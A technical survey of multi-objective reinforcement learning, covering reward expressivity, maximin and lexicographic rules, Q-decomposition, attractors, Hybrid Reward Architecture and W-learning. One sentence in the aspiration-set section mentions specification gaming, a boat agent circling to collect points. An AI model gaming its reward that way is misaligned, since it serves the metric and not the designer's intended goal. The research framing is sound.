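A weighted sum is the easiest rule to train on because the designer can apply the weights to each step's reward and then train an ordinary agent on the result. Adding up these weighted rewards always gives the same score as applying the weights to the totals. Maximin, which tries to make the lowest score across the goals as high as possible, has to be applied to the totals. If an agent receives (4, 0) on one step and (0, 4) on the next, the lower number is 0 on each step, but the totals are (4, 4), so the lower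 total is 4.

### What a single reward can express

A Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot in general reproduce maximin or a lexicographic order for an ordinary agent to learn. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. To express a rule, the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the rule does, in a game with the same states, actions, probabilities and discount factor.

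Their theorem states that if any Markovian reward expresses a rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards expresses it too. A rule that doesn't amount to a weighted sum therefore has no such reward. The other rules in the table above amount to one only in special cases:

| Rule | When a single Markovian reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic order | Leaving out goals on which every policy scores the same, any two goals rank the policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
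| Maximin | The same goal has the lowest return, or ties for it, under every policy |
| Number of thresholds reached | For each goal, either every policy reaches the threshold or none does |
| One goal maximised, with a threshold on another | Both goals rank the policies in the same order, or every policy reaches the threshold, or none exceeds it |

In each of these cases, the designer could drop all but one of the goals without changing the ranking.

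The proof begins by listing the average discounted number of times each policy takes each action in each state. A policy's expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so the expected return for any reward is a linear function of the same list. If a rule depends only on the returns for the original goals, a reward that expresses it must give equal returns to any two policies that have equal returns on all the original goals. Skalse and Abate show that a linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the original returns.

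When the designer applies maximin to average totals, A and B tie at 0, while a coin toss between them scores 5. No single reward can reproduce this ranking, because the coin toss's expected return is the average of A's and B's, so it must tie with them whenever they tie with each other.

A weighted sum fails to represent a lexicographic order for a different reason. In such an order, food might come first, with water used only to break ties. If both always came in whole numbers from 0 to 10, weights of 11 on food and 1 on water would work, since one unit of food would outweigh any difference in water. But a policy that sometimes acts at random can average 0.01 less food than another policy and one unit more water, and the weighted sum would then rank it higher. A larger weight on food only makes the problem rarer, and a weight of 0 on water would stop water from breaking ties.

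The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. Suppose a group and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

One way around the theorem is open to a designer who already knows that C is the right policy. A reward of 0 for the actions C takes and −1 for all others makes C the best policy. But training in a complex game rarely finds the best policy, and a reward that identifies only that policy may give the highest score to the wrong one among those that training does find. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly.

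The other way is to put more information into the state. If the state includes the food and water gathered so far, the designer can withhold the reward until the end of the game and then make it the lower of the two totals. This single Markovian reward expresses maximin for each game. Adding information to the state does not help with maximin applied to averages, because the coin-toss argument holds whatever the state contains.

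These two versions of maximin violate different conditions in the theorem by Bowling and colleagues on when one reward is enough. Maximin applied to averages violates independence, because A and B are equally good but a mix of the two is better than either. Maximin applied to each game satisfies independence but violates temporal γ-indifference. Two endings worth (0, 4) and (4, 0) both score 0 on their own. After an earlier step worth (4, 0), the first ending brings the score to 4 and the second leaves it at 0, so adding the same step to both changes the difference between their scores from 0 to 4.

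### The dispute over scalar reward

These results bear on a dispute about whether a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is enough for an intelligent agent. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They argue that a scalar reward can represent many kinds of goal, including weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They also prefer a general method over specialised ones for multiple goals or risk, because specialised solutions usually don't generalise, while a general solution also covers the special cases.

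In their reply, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that a game like Go may have a single clear objective, and that a scalar reward may be enough for an agent to learn abilities such as imitation. But they think most agents outside such games will have to balance several goals, as animals do with hunger, thirst and pain. Weighted sums rule out some compromises, and goals that work on very different timescales are hard to combine at every step. They also argue that vectors, not scalars, are the more general form of reward. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also works for scalars, but turning a vector into a scalar loses information.

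Their most practical argument concerns goals that change. They imagine a driverless car trained on a single reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designer has to change the reward and retrain the car. A car that receives the four rewards separately can learn good policies for many weightings in advance and switch to another as soon as the price rises.

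The claim about risk also needs qualifying. Suppose a designer prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Economists describe such caution with a curve that gives each extra unit less value than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no second Markovian reward can apply such a curve to the returns of the first across every conceivable history, because it can only stretch or shift them. They note an exception for tree-shaped games, in which each position can arise in only one way. Any finite game has this shape if its state records the whole history.

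Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the state contains. Silver and colleagues are right that, with enough memory in the state, a scalar reward can represent any rule that gives each finished game a score, including rules that are cautious or treat the goals evenly. But the designer must settle the rule before training, and an agent that receives only the final score can't determine how much food or water contributed to it. Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger case when preferences are likely to change or are hard to state in advance.

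### Soft maximin

Maximin ignores everything except the worst-served goal. It would prefer (4, 4) to (3.9, 100), giving up 96 units of water for a tenth of a unit of food. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested gentler versions. The most successful passes each goal's value x through a curve and adds up the results:

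f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

Each further gain on a goal adds less to the score, which favours balanced options. A and B each score ln 11 = 2.40, while C scores 2 ln 5 = 3.22, so the rule selects C. The option (3.9, 100) scores 6.20, so it ranks above C.

Under soft maximin, losses count disproportionately more as they grow. A gain of about 4.6 on one goal offsets a loss of 1 on the other, but offsetting a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 194 million. The method is therefore very sensitive to the scale of the rewards, even though it has no threshold to set.

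Smith and colleagues compared the rule with a plain sum and with an established method that first brings a safety goal up to a threshold and then maximises performance. In their BreakableBottles task, an agent collects bottles at one end of a row of tiles and must deliver two to the other. It can carry two at a time, but then has a 10% chance of dropping one on a tile along the way, and a dropped bottle breaks. UnbreakableBottles is the same except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle. In Doors, the agent should close doors behind it, and in Sokoban it should avoid pushing a box into a corner.

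Each agent played 5,000 training games, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. These are the average scores during training:

| Task | Plain sum | Threshold method | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | **6.54** |
| UnbreakableBottles | **28.76** | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | **4.38** |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | **10.76** | −10.29 |

The advantage in BreakableBottles was faster learning. After training, soft maximin and the threshold method scored almost the same. Faster learning still matters where mistakes do real damage, because the agent will make fewer of them during training.

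The researchers attribute the faster learning to the smoothness of the curve. A threshold gives the agent no credit for improvements beyond it, whereas the curve responds to every change. The advantage in BreakableBottles disappeared when they rounded the values into coarse steps before applying the curve, and also when they applied the curve to each reward instead of to the Q-values.

Changing the scale of the rewards had mixed effects. Making the delivery reward 100 times larger or smaller in BreakableBottles left soft maximin well ahead of the threshold method. Making the safety reward 100 times larger dropped soft maximin's score to −3.49, below the threshold method's −0.48. The threshold method had been carefully tuned for the original scale, which may explain part of its success in Sokoban. The test score also limits the comparison, because it was a weighted sum of performance and safety,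 with weights that Smith and colleagues describe as arbitrary.

With many goals, soft maximin could also leave an agent unable to act. If every available action causes a loss on some goal, doing nothing may score highest. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask a person for help when the curve rules out an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan remains.

### Aiming for a range

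All these rules tell the agent to maximize something. Dima and colleagues instead let the designer specify an acceptable range for the average totals, which they call an aspiration set. For example, the designer might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. This defines a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost, and once the agent is within that set, it has no reason to lower the price further. The aim is to avoid specification gaming, as when the boat drove in circles for points.

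Their algorithm needs a full model of the game, including the probability of each outcome. It first works out which average totals are still possible from each state. At each step, it then does the following:

1. It chooses a probability for each action and a target range for each action's result, so that the results average out within the current range.
2. It draws an action from these probabilities and takes it.
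3. It sees which state follows and sets a new range for the rest of the game, using only totals that are still possible from there.

Suppose the agent needs an average of 5 food, and its next action is equally likely to bring 2 food or none. It could aim for 3 more if it gets the 2 food and 5 more if it gets none, or for 4 more in both cases. Both plans average 5. If the agent can achieve at least one result in the range it starts with, the algorithm can guarantee that the agent's average totals will fall within that range.

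Calculating the exact set of possible totals would be slow when there are many goals, so the algorithm uses a simpler shape inside that set. With two goals, the shape is a triangle whose corners are the average totals of three known policies. The guarantee still holds as long as the designer's range overlaps the triangle.

The agent can usually stay within the range in many ways, so it can use the remaining freedom to choose cautious actions. However, the designer has to be careful, because a range set for the average result doesn't limit the result of each game. For example, an aspiration of 4 to 6 food and 4 to 6 water allows the coin toss between A and B, because its average is (5, 5), even though every individual game misses both targets.

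### Agents that need rewards after training

Treating goals evenly within each game requires memory. In a two-step example from Vamplew and Foale, the designer scores each game by maximin, which means by the lower of the two reward totals. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability. Both outcomes lead to the same state, where the agent chooses between a final reward of (4, 0) and one of (0, 4). The agent must remember the first reward to reliably choose the other one and finish with (4, 4).

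An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the opposite one and always finish with (4, 4), for a score of 4. Without that memory, it chooses wrongly half the time and finishes with (8, 0) or (0, 8), so its average score is 2. Researchers usually solve this by giving the agent an augmented state, which combines the state of the game with the discounted rewards received so far.

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state needs the rewards for as long as it plays, even if its policy never changes, because without them it can't update the running totals that determine its next action. Earlier work had overlooked this. An ordinary agent with a single reward no longer needs that reward when it has finished learning, because its policy depends only on the state of the game.

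This is rarely a problem in a video game, where the program that calculates the rewards during training is still available afterwards, but it can be a serious problem for robots. Some robots learn to fold clothes or handle liquids using motion sensors and thermal cameras that measure their success, and then work without that equipment. A robot with an augmented state would have to keep the equipment, and a failed sensor could prevent the robot from following its policy even if it could still see normally.

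Some agents don't need running totals of their rewards. If the game involves no chance, or if all the rewards come at the end, an agent may always have the same totals when it reaches a given state. The totals then add no information to the state, although some learning algorithms still use them to choose an action.

For cases where the real rewards won't be available, Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict them. The training games provide plenty of examples, but a prediction can't replace information that the agent never sees. In their example, the model would predict the average reward of (2, 2) for the first step every time, so the agent would still have to guess and would average 2. It might do even worse, because it would never have seen a running total of (2, 2) in training.

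The example then adds another first move, which leads to a certain total of (3, 3). An agent that can see its rewards should ignore this move because it can score 4 without it, but an agent that can't see them should take it because 3 is better than an average of 2. If the designer expects the rewards to be missing later, the agent should therefore train with the predicted rewards in its state from the start, so that it learns to choose the safer move.

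## Choosing actions by adding up the goals' values

A designer who has settled on a weighted sum of several goals can train one ordinary agent on the combined reward, or give each goal its own module and add up the modules' Q-values whenever the agent has to move. The main reason to use modules is that they have fewer states. The bunny's two modules have 625 states each, while a single learner would have 15,625. A second wolf would multiply the single learner's states by 25, to 390,625, but would add only another 625 if it had its own module.

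In larger games, a table of values is possible only if the game is split into modules that each track part of the state. Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man, has about 10²⁸ states. A module that tracks only the player's position and whether one particular fruit is still there has 152 states (76 positions × 2).

### Q-decomposition

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe the standard method. The designer splits the total reward into parts that add up to the whole, one for each module. The agent then repeats four steps:

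1. Each module reports its Q-value for every available action.
2. The agent adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the largest sum.
3. Each module receives its own part of the reward.
4. Each module updates its Q-values with Sarsa, using the action that the agent takes next.

For example, the bunny's modules might report these values for three of its moves:

| Module | North | East | West |
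|---|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.1 |
| AvoidWolf | 0.6 | −0.9 | **0.8** |
| Sum | **1.1** | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The bunny goes north, although neither module gives north its highest value. If each module had output only its highest-valued move, the agent would have had one recommendation for east and one for west, and no way to find the compromise. Russell and Zimdars likewise say that their approach has advantages over designs in which the modules recommend actions.

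In the same year, *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (Sprague and Ballard, 2003) introduced a very similar algorithm, GM-Sarsa(0). Earlier methods found the best policy for each goal separately and then merged the results. Sprague and Ballard objected that policies trained separately may work badly together, so their modules learn while sharing control of the agent.

### The illusion of control

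A designer could instead train every module with Q-learning. Each module then values a move as if it will also control every later one, a mistake that researchers call the illusion of control. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the order of two operations:

Σⱼ max Qⱼ(s′, ·) ≥ max Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, ·)

The left side adds up the values of each module's own best action in the next state s′. The right side adds up the modules' values for each action and then takes the highest total, since the agent can take only one action. The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every module. Otherwise the left side is larger, so Q-learning overestimates the value of the next state.

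Adding up the goals' values can stop an agent from doing anything. For example, suppose an agent is at a junction with a fruit one step away to the north, east and west, and a wall to the south. Every route from one fruit to another runs through the junction. Eating a fruit earns a reward of 1, and each fruit has its own module.

If the agent goes north, the north module receives 1 at once. The other two modules each value the move as if the agent will then go back to the centre and on to that module's fruit. This takes two more steps, so each value is γ², and the sum is 1 + 2γ². If the agent walks into the wall, it stays in the centre, and each module values the move as if the agent will reach that module's fruit on the next step. Each value is then γ, and the sum is 3γ.

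Waiting has the larger sum when 3γ > 1 + 2γ², or equivalently (2γ − 1)(1 − γ) > 0, which holds for any γ between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 2.70 for waiting and 2.62 for going for a fruit, so the agent waits. Waiting changes nothing, so the agent keeps waiting and never eats. In the original example from Laroche and colleagues, the fruits are two steps away, which multiplies both sums by γ and gives the same range of γ.

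They call such a state an attractor. With equal weights, it is a state where

max Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, ·) < γ Σⱼ max Qⱼ(s, ·)

The right-hand side is the sum of the modules' values for staying put. The agent is like Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. A coin toss would save the donkey, whose two options are equally good, but it wouldn't help the agent, because waiting has a strictly higher sum than going for any fruit. Even an agent that can't stand still can get stuck, wandering around a group of similar states without ever finishing a task.

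### Learning from the moves the agent makes

Sarsa removes the attractor because it uses the value of the agent's actual next move. If the modules start with the mistaken values above and the agent waits twice, each module's target for waiting falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a learning rate of 1, one update lowers the sum for waiting from 2.70 to 2.43, below the 2.62 for taking a fruit. If the agent still kept waiting, the sum would shrink towards 0, the true return of an agent that never moves.

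An agent that collects the fruits one after another eats on steps 1, 3 and 5. Once the modules have learned the values of that policy, the comparison at γ = 0.9 looks like this:

| Action in the centre | Sum with Q-learning in each module | Sum with the agent's actual policy |
|---|---|---|
| Take a fruit | 1 + 2γ² = 2.62 | 1 + γ² + γ⁴ = **2.47** |
| Wait for one step | 3γ = **2.70** | γ(1 + γ² + γ⁴) = 2.22 |

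Waiting now delays every reward by one step and gains nothing, so taking a fruit is better for any γ below 1.

The same argument works for any game if every module observes the full state. Let a* be the action with the largest sum in the next state. Adding up the modules' targets gives:

Σⱼ [rⱼ + γQⱼ(s′, a*)] = r + γ max Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, ·)

The right-hand side is the Q-learning target for the total reward r. Laroche and colleagues use this to prove that the sums converge to the values of the best policy for the total reward. Russell and Zimdars had reported the same result for modules that learn with Sarsa. They also reported that modules using Q-learning lead to a worse policy overall.

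But modules that observe the full state lose the advantage of small tables. FindFood's state leaves out the wolf's position, so its value estimates can't account for exactly when the bunny will turn away from the food. At best, they average over the places where the wolf might be. Laroche and colleagues have no proof that modules converge when they observe only part of the state, although their modules did converge in every experiment. Russell and Zimdars say that smaller state spaces are possible in some cases.

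Learning about the shared policy also makes each module's values depend on the other modules. If the designer adds a second wolf or doubles the weight on safety, the bunny will move differently, and FindFood's values will be out of date. Q-learning suffers from the illusion of control, but its values remain correct for what FindFood could achieve alone, so the designer can change the weights or add a module without retraining FindFood.

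There are two other ways to avoid attractors. One is to lower γ. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state can't be an attractor if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four moves, the limit is 1/3. A γ that low makes the agent very short-sighted, because a fruit ten steps away is worth only about 0.00005.

The other is to have each module value its moves as if all later moves will be random. An average of sums equals a sum of averages, so it no longer matters whether the values are added before or after averaging. However, the agent becomes too cautious near danger. For instance, it would avoid a safe bridge because someone walking at random would probably fall off.

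### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues compared these methods in the game Pac-Boy. The player moves through an 11×11 maze with 76 open squares, 75 of which each have an even chance of holding a fruit. Two ghosts wander at random. Eating a fruit adds 1 point, touching a ghost subtracts 10, and the game ends after the last fruit or 300 steps. Each possible fruit position had its own module.

| How the modules value later moves | γ | Result |
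|---|---|---|
| As their own best moves (Q-learning) | 0.9 | Went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close |
| As their own best moves (Q-learning) | 0.4 | Played almost optimally |
| As random moves | 0.9 | Seldom ate every fruit |
| As the agent's actual moves | 0.9 | Played almost optimally |

The first agent scored barely better than a simple single learner. It avoided the ghosts perfectly and had learned where the fruit was, so its only serious fault was the attractor. Changing γ to 0.4 fixed this. That value is above the guaranteed limit of 1/3 but below the 0.5 at which the three-fruit junction becomes a trap. With γ at 0.4, the agent learned slightly faster than the last one and tended to finish about 20 turns sooner, because heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze.

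The low discount factor worked less well once the researchers added random noise to every module's reward. At γ = 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth 0.0003, which noise can easily obscure, while at γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.39. The agent that learned from its actual moves did better than the agent with the low discount factor, even when the noise in its own rewards had 100 times the variance.

A smaller experiment in the same paper helps to explain why designers use sums they know to be wrong. The researchers calculated exact values for collecting five fruits on a 5×5 grid, then trained neural networks to reproduce them from 1,000 examples. The exact values for the real task led to better play than the exact sums of separate Q-learning values. But networks trained on the sums played better than networks trained on the real task's values, because the sums were much easier to learn. Attractors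 spoiled this advantage when γ was close to 1.

### Ms. Pac-Man

The best-known result for this approach came from the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets and fruit in a maze while four ghosts chase her. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward and its own set of Q-values. They stored the Q-values for Ms. Pac-Man in tables, although in the general design each set comes from a separate output, or head, of one neural network.

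The agent learned nearly 1,800 functions, each estimating how readily a player moving at random would reach one location in a maze. It valued a pellet by multiplying the function for the pellet's location by the points the pellet was worth. Ghosts had a large negative multiplier. Because all these functions describe a random player, the agent avoided the illusion of control.

| Player | Average score, fixed start | Average score, random start |
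|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | **25,304** | **23,770** |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning agent | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, a standard algorithm, given the positions of the objects | 2,423 | 589 |

These scores made the system the strongest learning agent for this game in 2017, but they don't show how much of the gain came from adding up values. Van Seijen and colleagues built a lot of knowledge into the program, including the position of every object and a separate reward for each one. The last row shows that the positions alone did little for A3C, a standard algorithm that did not have the separate rewards or the functions for each location.

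The group also reported that the agent reached the maximum possible score, 999,990 points. In that experiment, the agent recorded its moves from every level it completed without dying and repeated them when it met the same level again. This worked only because the game always started the same way, and van Seijen and colleagues say the method does not generalise.

An earlier version of the agent reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets were left, their values added up to very little, while the ghosts' negative values stayed just as large, so the agent kept away from the ghosts and didn't finish the level. Further training made this worse because the agent learned to avoid the ghosts even more strongly. The researchers fixed the problem by rescaling the total for all the point-scoring objects to lie between 0 and 1 and giving the ghosts a new multiplier of −10,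 so that each remaining pellet counts for more as the others disappear.

#### Later versions

Later researchers kept the separate values but changed how the modules learn. A 2020 method called RD² trains every module on the action with the largest sum, as Q-decomposition does. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the whole range of possible returns from each source of reward and how those returns vary together. For example, an agent may be likely to collect either of two rewards at opposite ends of a one-way maze but unable to collect both in the same game.

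Zhang and colleagues' agent matched or beat the Hybrid Reward Architecture on six Atari games, with three training runs each. On several of these games, it did not beat MMDQN, an agent that predicts a range of returns for the total reward without splitting it, so splitting the reward does not always improve results. Zhang and colleagues divided the rewards only by type, such as points for monsters and points for pellets, so their test is weak evidence about the much finer division that worked in Ms. Pac-Man.

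Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, proved convergence for a large family of algorithms that includes Q-decomposition. They also warn that a single module's value can't be interpreted on its own, for example as the expected return from that module's reward, because every module learns from the jointly chosen action. This warning seems too strong for plain Q-decomposition. Once the shared policy has settled, FindFood's value is the food reward that the bunny can expect under that policy. It does not show how much food the bunny could get if FindFood chose every move.

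Such systems also no longer have to add up values. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares a selector that runs one module at a time with one that weights all the modules. Some of the modules contain handwritten rules instead of learned values.

### Four bodily needs

Separate modules can help even when they don't make the tables smaller. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with four needs, comparable to food, water and warmth. Each need's level starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.004 per step, and its target is 5. The agent raises a level by moving to places rich in the matching resource, and the four resources lie in different corners of a grid.

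Each module's reward is the drop in (5 − h)², where h is the level of its need. Raising the level from 1 to 1.5 gives a reward of 16 − 12.25 = 3.75, while raising it from 4 to 4.5 gives only 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. An urgent need, meaning one with a low level, therefore has larger Q-values and more influence on the sum, so no separate component has to decide which need is urgent.

Dulberg and colleagues compared this agent with a single network trained on one combined reward. Both had about 1.09 million parameters and received the same information, including all four levels. Each agent learned during one continuous life of 30,000 steps. The share of random moves fell from 100% to 1% over a period that ranged from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network did better with longer periods of random exploration. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks with almost no random exploration.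 They suggest that the modules explore for one another, since a trip to find water also gives the food module experience of a new part of the grid.

In another test, the researchers fixed one need's level at 20 halfway through training, a value neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three needs close to their targets, while the single network let them drift and did not clearly recover. The researchers ran each agent 50 times, but only in this small world.

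The modules used Q-learning, so they were open to the illusion of control. The experiment may have avoided attractors because its discount factor, γ = 0.5, was exactly where the range for the three-fruit trap begins. The researchers chose this value because it suited the single network best, and they did not report how the modular agent performed with a higher γ.

### When one goal's rewards are larger

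Urgent needs had more influence in that experiment because the designers had put all four rewards on the same scale. Trouble starts when the scales differ by accident. If somebody else had written FindFood with a reward of 10 for a meal instead of 1, and −1 instead of −0.1 for each hungry step, all its Q-values would be ten times larger:

| Module | North | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindFood, rewards ten times larger | 5 | **8** | 1 |
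| AvoidWolf | 0.6 | −0.9 | **0.8** |
| Sum | 5.6 | **7.1** | 1.8 |

The bunny now walks into the wolf. FindFood still ranks the three moves in the same order and would behave the same on its own, so testing each module separately would not reveal the problem. Simpkins and Isbell found that agents that add up their modules' preferences perform worse when the reward scales don't match, so a designer can't simply combine modules written by different people.

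Reward scales can also vary widely within a single game. Fatemi and Tavakoli note that rewards in Ms. Pac-Man run from 10 for a pellet to 5,000 for a banana. They suggest sorting rewards by size into separate modules, so that each module learns from numbers between 0 and 1. The agent then restores the sizes with weights such as 1, 10 and 100 when it adds up the values. This makes learning easier, but the large rewards still dominate the sum. An error of 0.02 in the module with a weight of 100 changes the total by 2, twice the largest reward in the module with a weight of 1.

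### Restricting the lower goals

Even a very large weight on safety doesn't guarantee that it will always come first. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a form of lexicographic order with some tolerance. The agent learns the goals from the most important to the least:

1. It learns Q-values for the first goal without any restriction.
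2. In each state, it keeps only the actions whose Q-value for that goal is within a tolerance ε of the best one.
3. It learns the next goal using only those actions, and then removes any that are too poor for this goal as well.
4. It continues in this way down to the last goal, which decides among the actions that remain.

The remaining actions are called the action indifference space, because the higher goals accept all of them. For n goals, the result can still be written as a sum:

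Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln cₙ₋₁(s, a) + Qₙ(s, a)

Here cᵢ is 1 if goal i accepts the action and 0 if it doesn't. An accepted action adds ln 1 = 0, while a rejected one adds minus infinity, which no reward for a lower goal can offset.

Suppose AvoidWolf comes first and ε is 0.3. West has the highest value for AvoidWolf, 0.8, so the bunny may also go north, at 0.6, but not east. FindFood prefers north to west, and still does when its rewards are ten times larger. (This bunny always takes the best remaining move. The agents in the paper choose at random, with better moves more likely.)

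The method still depends partly on scale, because ε is measured in the units of the higher goal. If AvoidWolf's rewards were ten times larger, west would be worth 8 and north 6, and an ε of 0.3 would leave only west. With the original rewards and an ε of 2, all three moves would remain, and the bunny would go east into the wolf.

Rietz and colleagues first tested the method on an agent that had to reach the top of a flat area without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. They trained a module for each goal separately, then combined the modules without further training. The agent never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck inside the U. This was another example of the illusion of control, because the module for reaching the top had learned its values as if the agent could drive straight through the obstacle. Retraining that module with only the accepted actions, using just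 the data from the earlier training, solved the problem. The agent then did about as well as a conventional path-planning program.

They also compared it with five other methods, including a version of Q-decomposition. Only the new method avoided all collisions while learning to reach the goal. Some of the others reached the goal faster by cutting through the obstacle. In a simulation of a robot arm with nine control inputs, the new method kept the arm out of a forbidden area, while an agent that added the two goals' Q-values moved the arm through it.

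Rietz and colleagues describe their formula as a single reward for a lexicographic problem. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that no ordinary reward can express a lexicographic order except in special cases, because the proof concerns rewards that rank every policy correctly. The formula gives minus infinity to every policy that ever takes a rejected action, so it doesn't rank those policies against each other. It also depends on the Q-values of the higher goals, which the agent has to learn first, and on tolerances that the designer sets by hand.

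Those tolerances can be difficult to choose when a neural network estimates the Q-values, because the scale of those values may be hard to judge. Rietz and colleagues suggest looking at the values in a few important states, such as one right beside the obstacle, and setting ε low enough to exclude the actions the agent must not take.

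## Letting goals compete for control of the next action

Adding up the modules' values can lead an agent to a move that none of its modules ranks first. In other selection mechanisms, the modules compete in each state, and the agent pursues the winner's goal by making the move that module ranks first. No separate component picks the winner, so each module has to supply a number that reflects how much the choice of move matters to its goal.

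### W-learning

The Q-value of a module's highest-valued move is a poor choice for this number. When the wolf is far away, AvoidWolf may give every move a value close to 1, even though the choice of move hardly affects its goal. *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) proposed using the value a module loses when the agent follows another module instead. Each module keeps an estimate of this loss for every state, called its W-value, and the agent follows the module with the highest W-value in the current state.

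Suppose a module's favourite move in state s is a, but the agent makes another module's move. This brings the first module a reward r and leads to state s′. The first module then updates its W-value:

W(s) ← (1 − α)W(s) + α[Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q(s′, ·))]

In the square brackets, Q(s, a) is the return the module predicted for its own move, and the rest estimates its return after the move the agent actually made. Once the Q-values are accurate, the difference averages out at the Q-value of the module's favourite move minus the Q-value of the other move. For the bunny in the previous section, this gives:

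| Module | North | East | West | Loss when the bunny follows the other module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| AvoidWolf | 0.6 | −0.9 | **0.8** | 0.8 − (−0.9) = **1.7** |

Suppose both W-values start at 0 and the bunny first follows FindFood. It goes east into the wolf, and AvoidWolf's W-value rises towards 1.7. The next time the bunny is in this state, it follows AvoidWolf and goes west. FindFood's W-value then rises towards 0.7, which isn't enough to regain control, so the bunny keeps following AvoidWolf in this state.

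Adding up the Q-values would send the bunny north, where FindFood loses 0.3 and AvoidWolf loses 0.2. Their total loss is smaller than the 0.7 FindFood loses if the bunny goes west. W-learning can't choose north as a compromise because neither module suggests it. But the modules don't have to report a value for every move, and they don't compete when they agree. If the bunny were between the wolf and the food, both modules might suggest the same move, and neither would lose anything.

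Only the modules that the agent did not follow update their W-values. If the winner updated too, its predictions would match its results, so its W-value would shrink towards 0 until another module overtook it, and control would keep switching between modules. Humphrys sketches a proof that, under the existing rule, the competition in each state eventually settles on a winner if the world is finite and the expected losses all differ.

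With three or more modules, the winner may depend on which module the agent follows first. Suppose A would lose 3 if the agent followed B, B would lose 9 if the agent followed C, and no other choice would cause any loss. If the agent starts with B, A's W-value rises to 3 and A takes over. A then keeps control because following it causes the others no loss. If the agent starts with C, B's W-value rises to 9 and B takes over. A's W-value can then rise only to 3, so B keeps control. It is therefore only roughly true that the module with the largest expected loss wins.

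The losses are also rough estimates. Each module learns by Q-learning, so the illusion of control can make it underestimate the harm of losing control of a single move.

#### A foraging robot

Humphrys tested the method on a simulated robot that had to carry food to a nest and avoid a predator on a 10×10 grid. The robot had three modules, for food, the nest and the predator, which tracked 39 states between them. A single learner would have needed 1,800. A search program modelled on evolution tried different rewards for the modules, and W-learning decided which module controlled each state. Humphrys compared the best robots with four handwritten programs, giving points for each piece of food and taking points away for each encounter with the predator:

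| Points per piece of food | Points lost per encounter | Best handwritten program | Best robot with W-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 351.1 | **364.6** |
| 10 | 1 | 34.7 | **36.1** |
| 1 | 1 | 3.23 | **3.24** |
| 1 | 10 | **2.93** | 2.84 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.39 | **2.61** |

The differences are small, and picking the best of several hundred candidates favours robots that were lucky in the test. The way the modules came to work together is more interesting. In the robot that did best when food mattered most, the food module usually had control until the robot picked something up. Its W-values then fell below zero, meaning it did better by following another module than it had predicted for its own move. The nest module took over and steered the robot home, which the food module couldn't have done because its state did not include the direction of the nest.

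Like sums, W-values depend on the scale of the rewards. If FindFood's rewards were ten times larger, its loss would be 7 instead of 0.7, and the bunny would go east into the wolf. Humphrys considers this useful because a designer can make a goal stronger by increasing its rewards, but Simpkins and Isbell treat the same kind of dependence as a defect.

#### Replacing the tables with networks

*Deep W-Networks* (Hribar, Hackett and Dusparic, 2022) extended W-learning to games with too many states to store in a table. In this version, called deep W-learning, each goal has one neural network for its Q-values and another for its W-values. The W-networks start training later, when the Q-values are more reliable.

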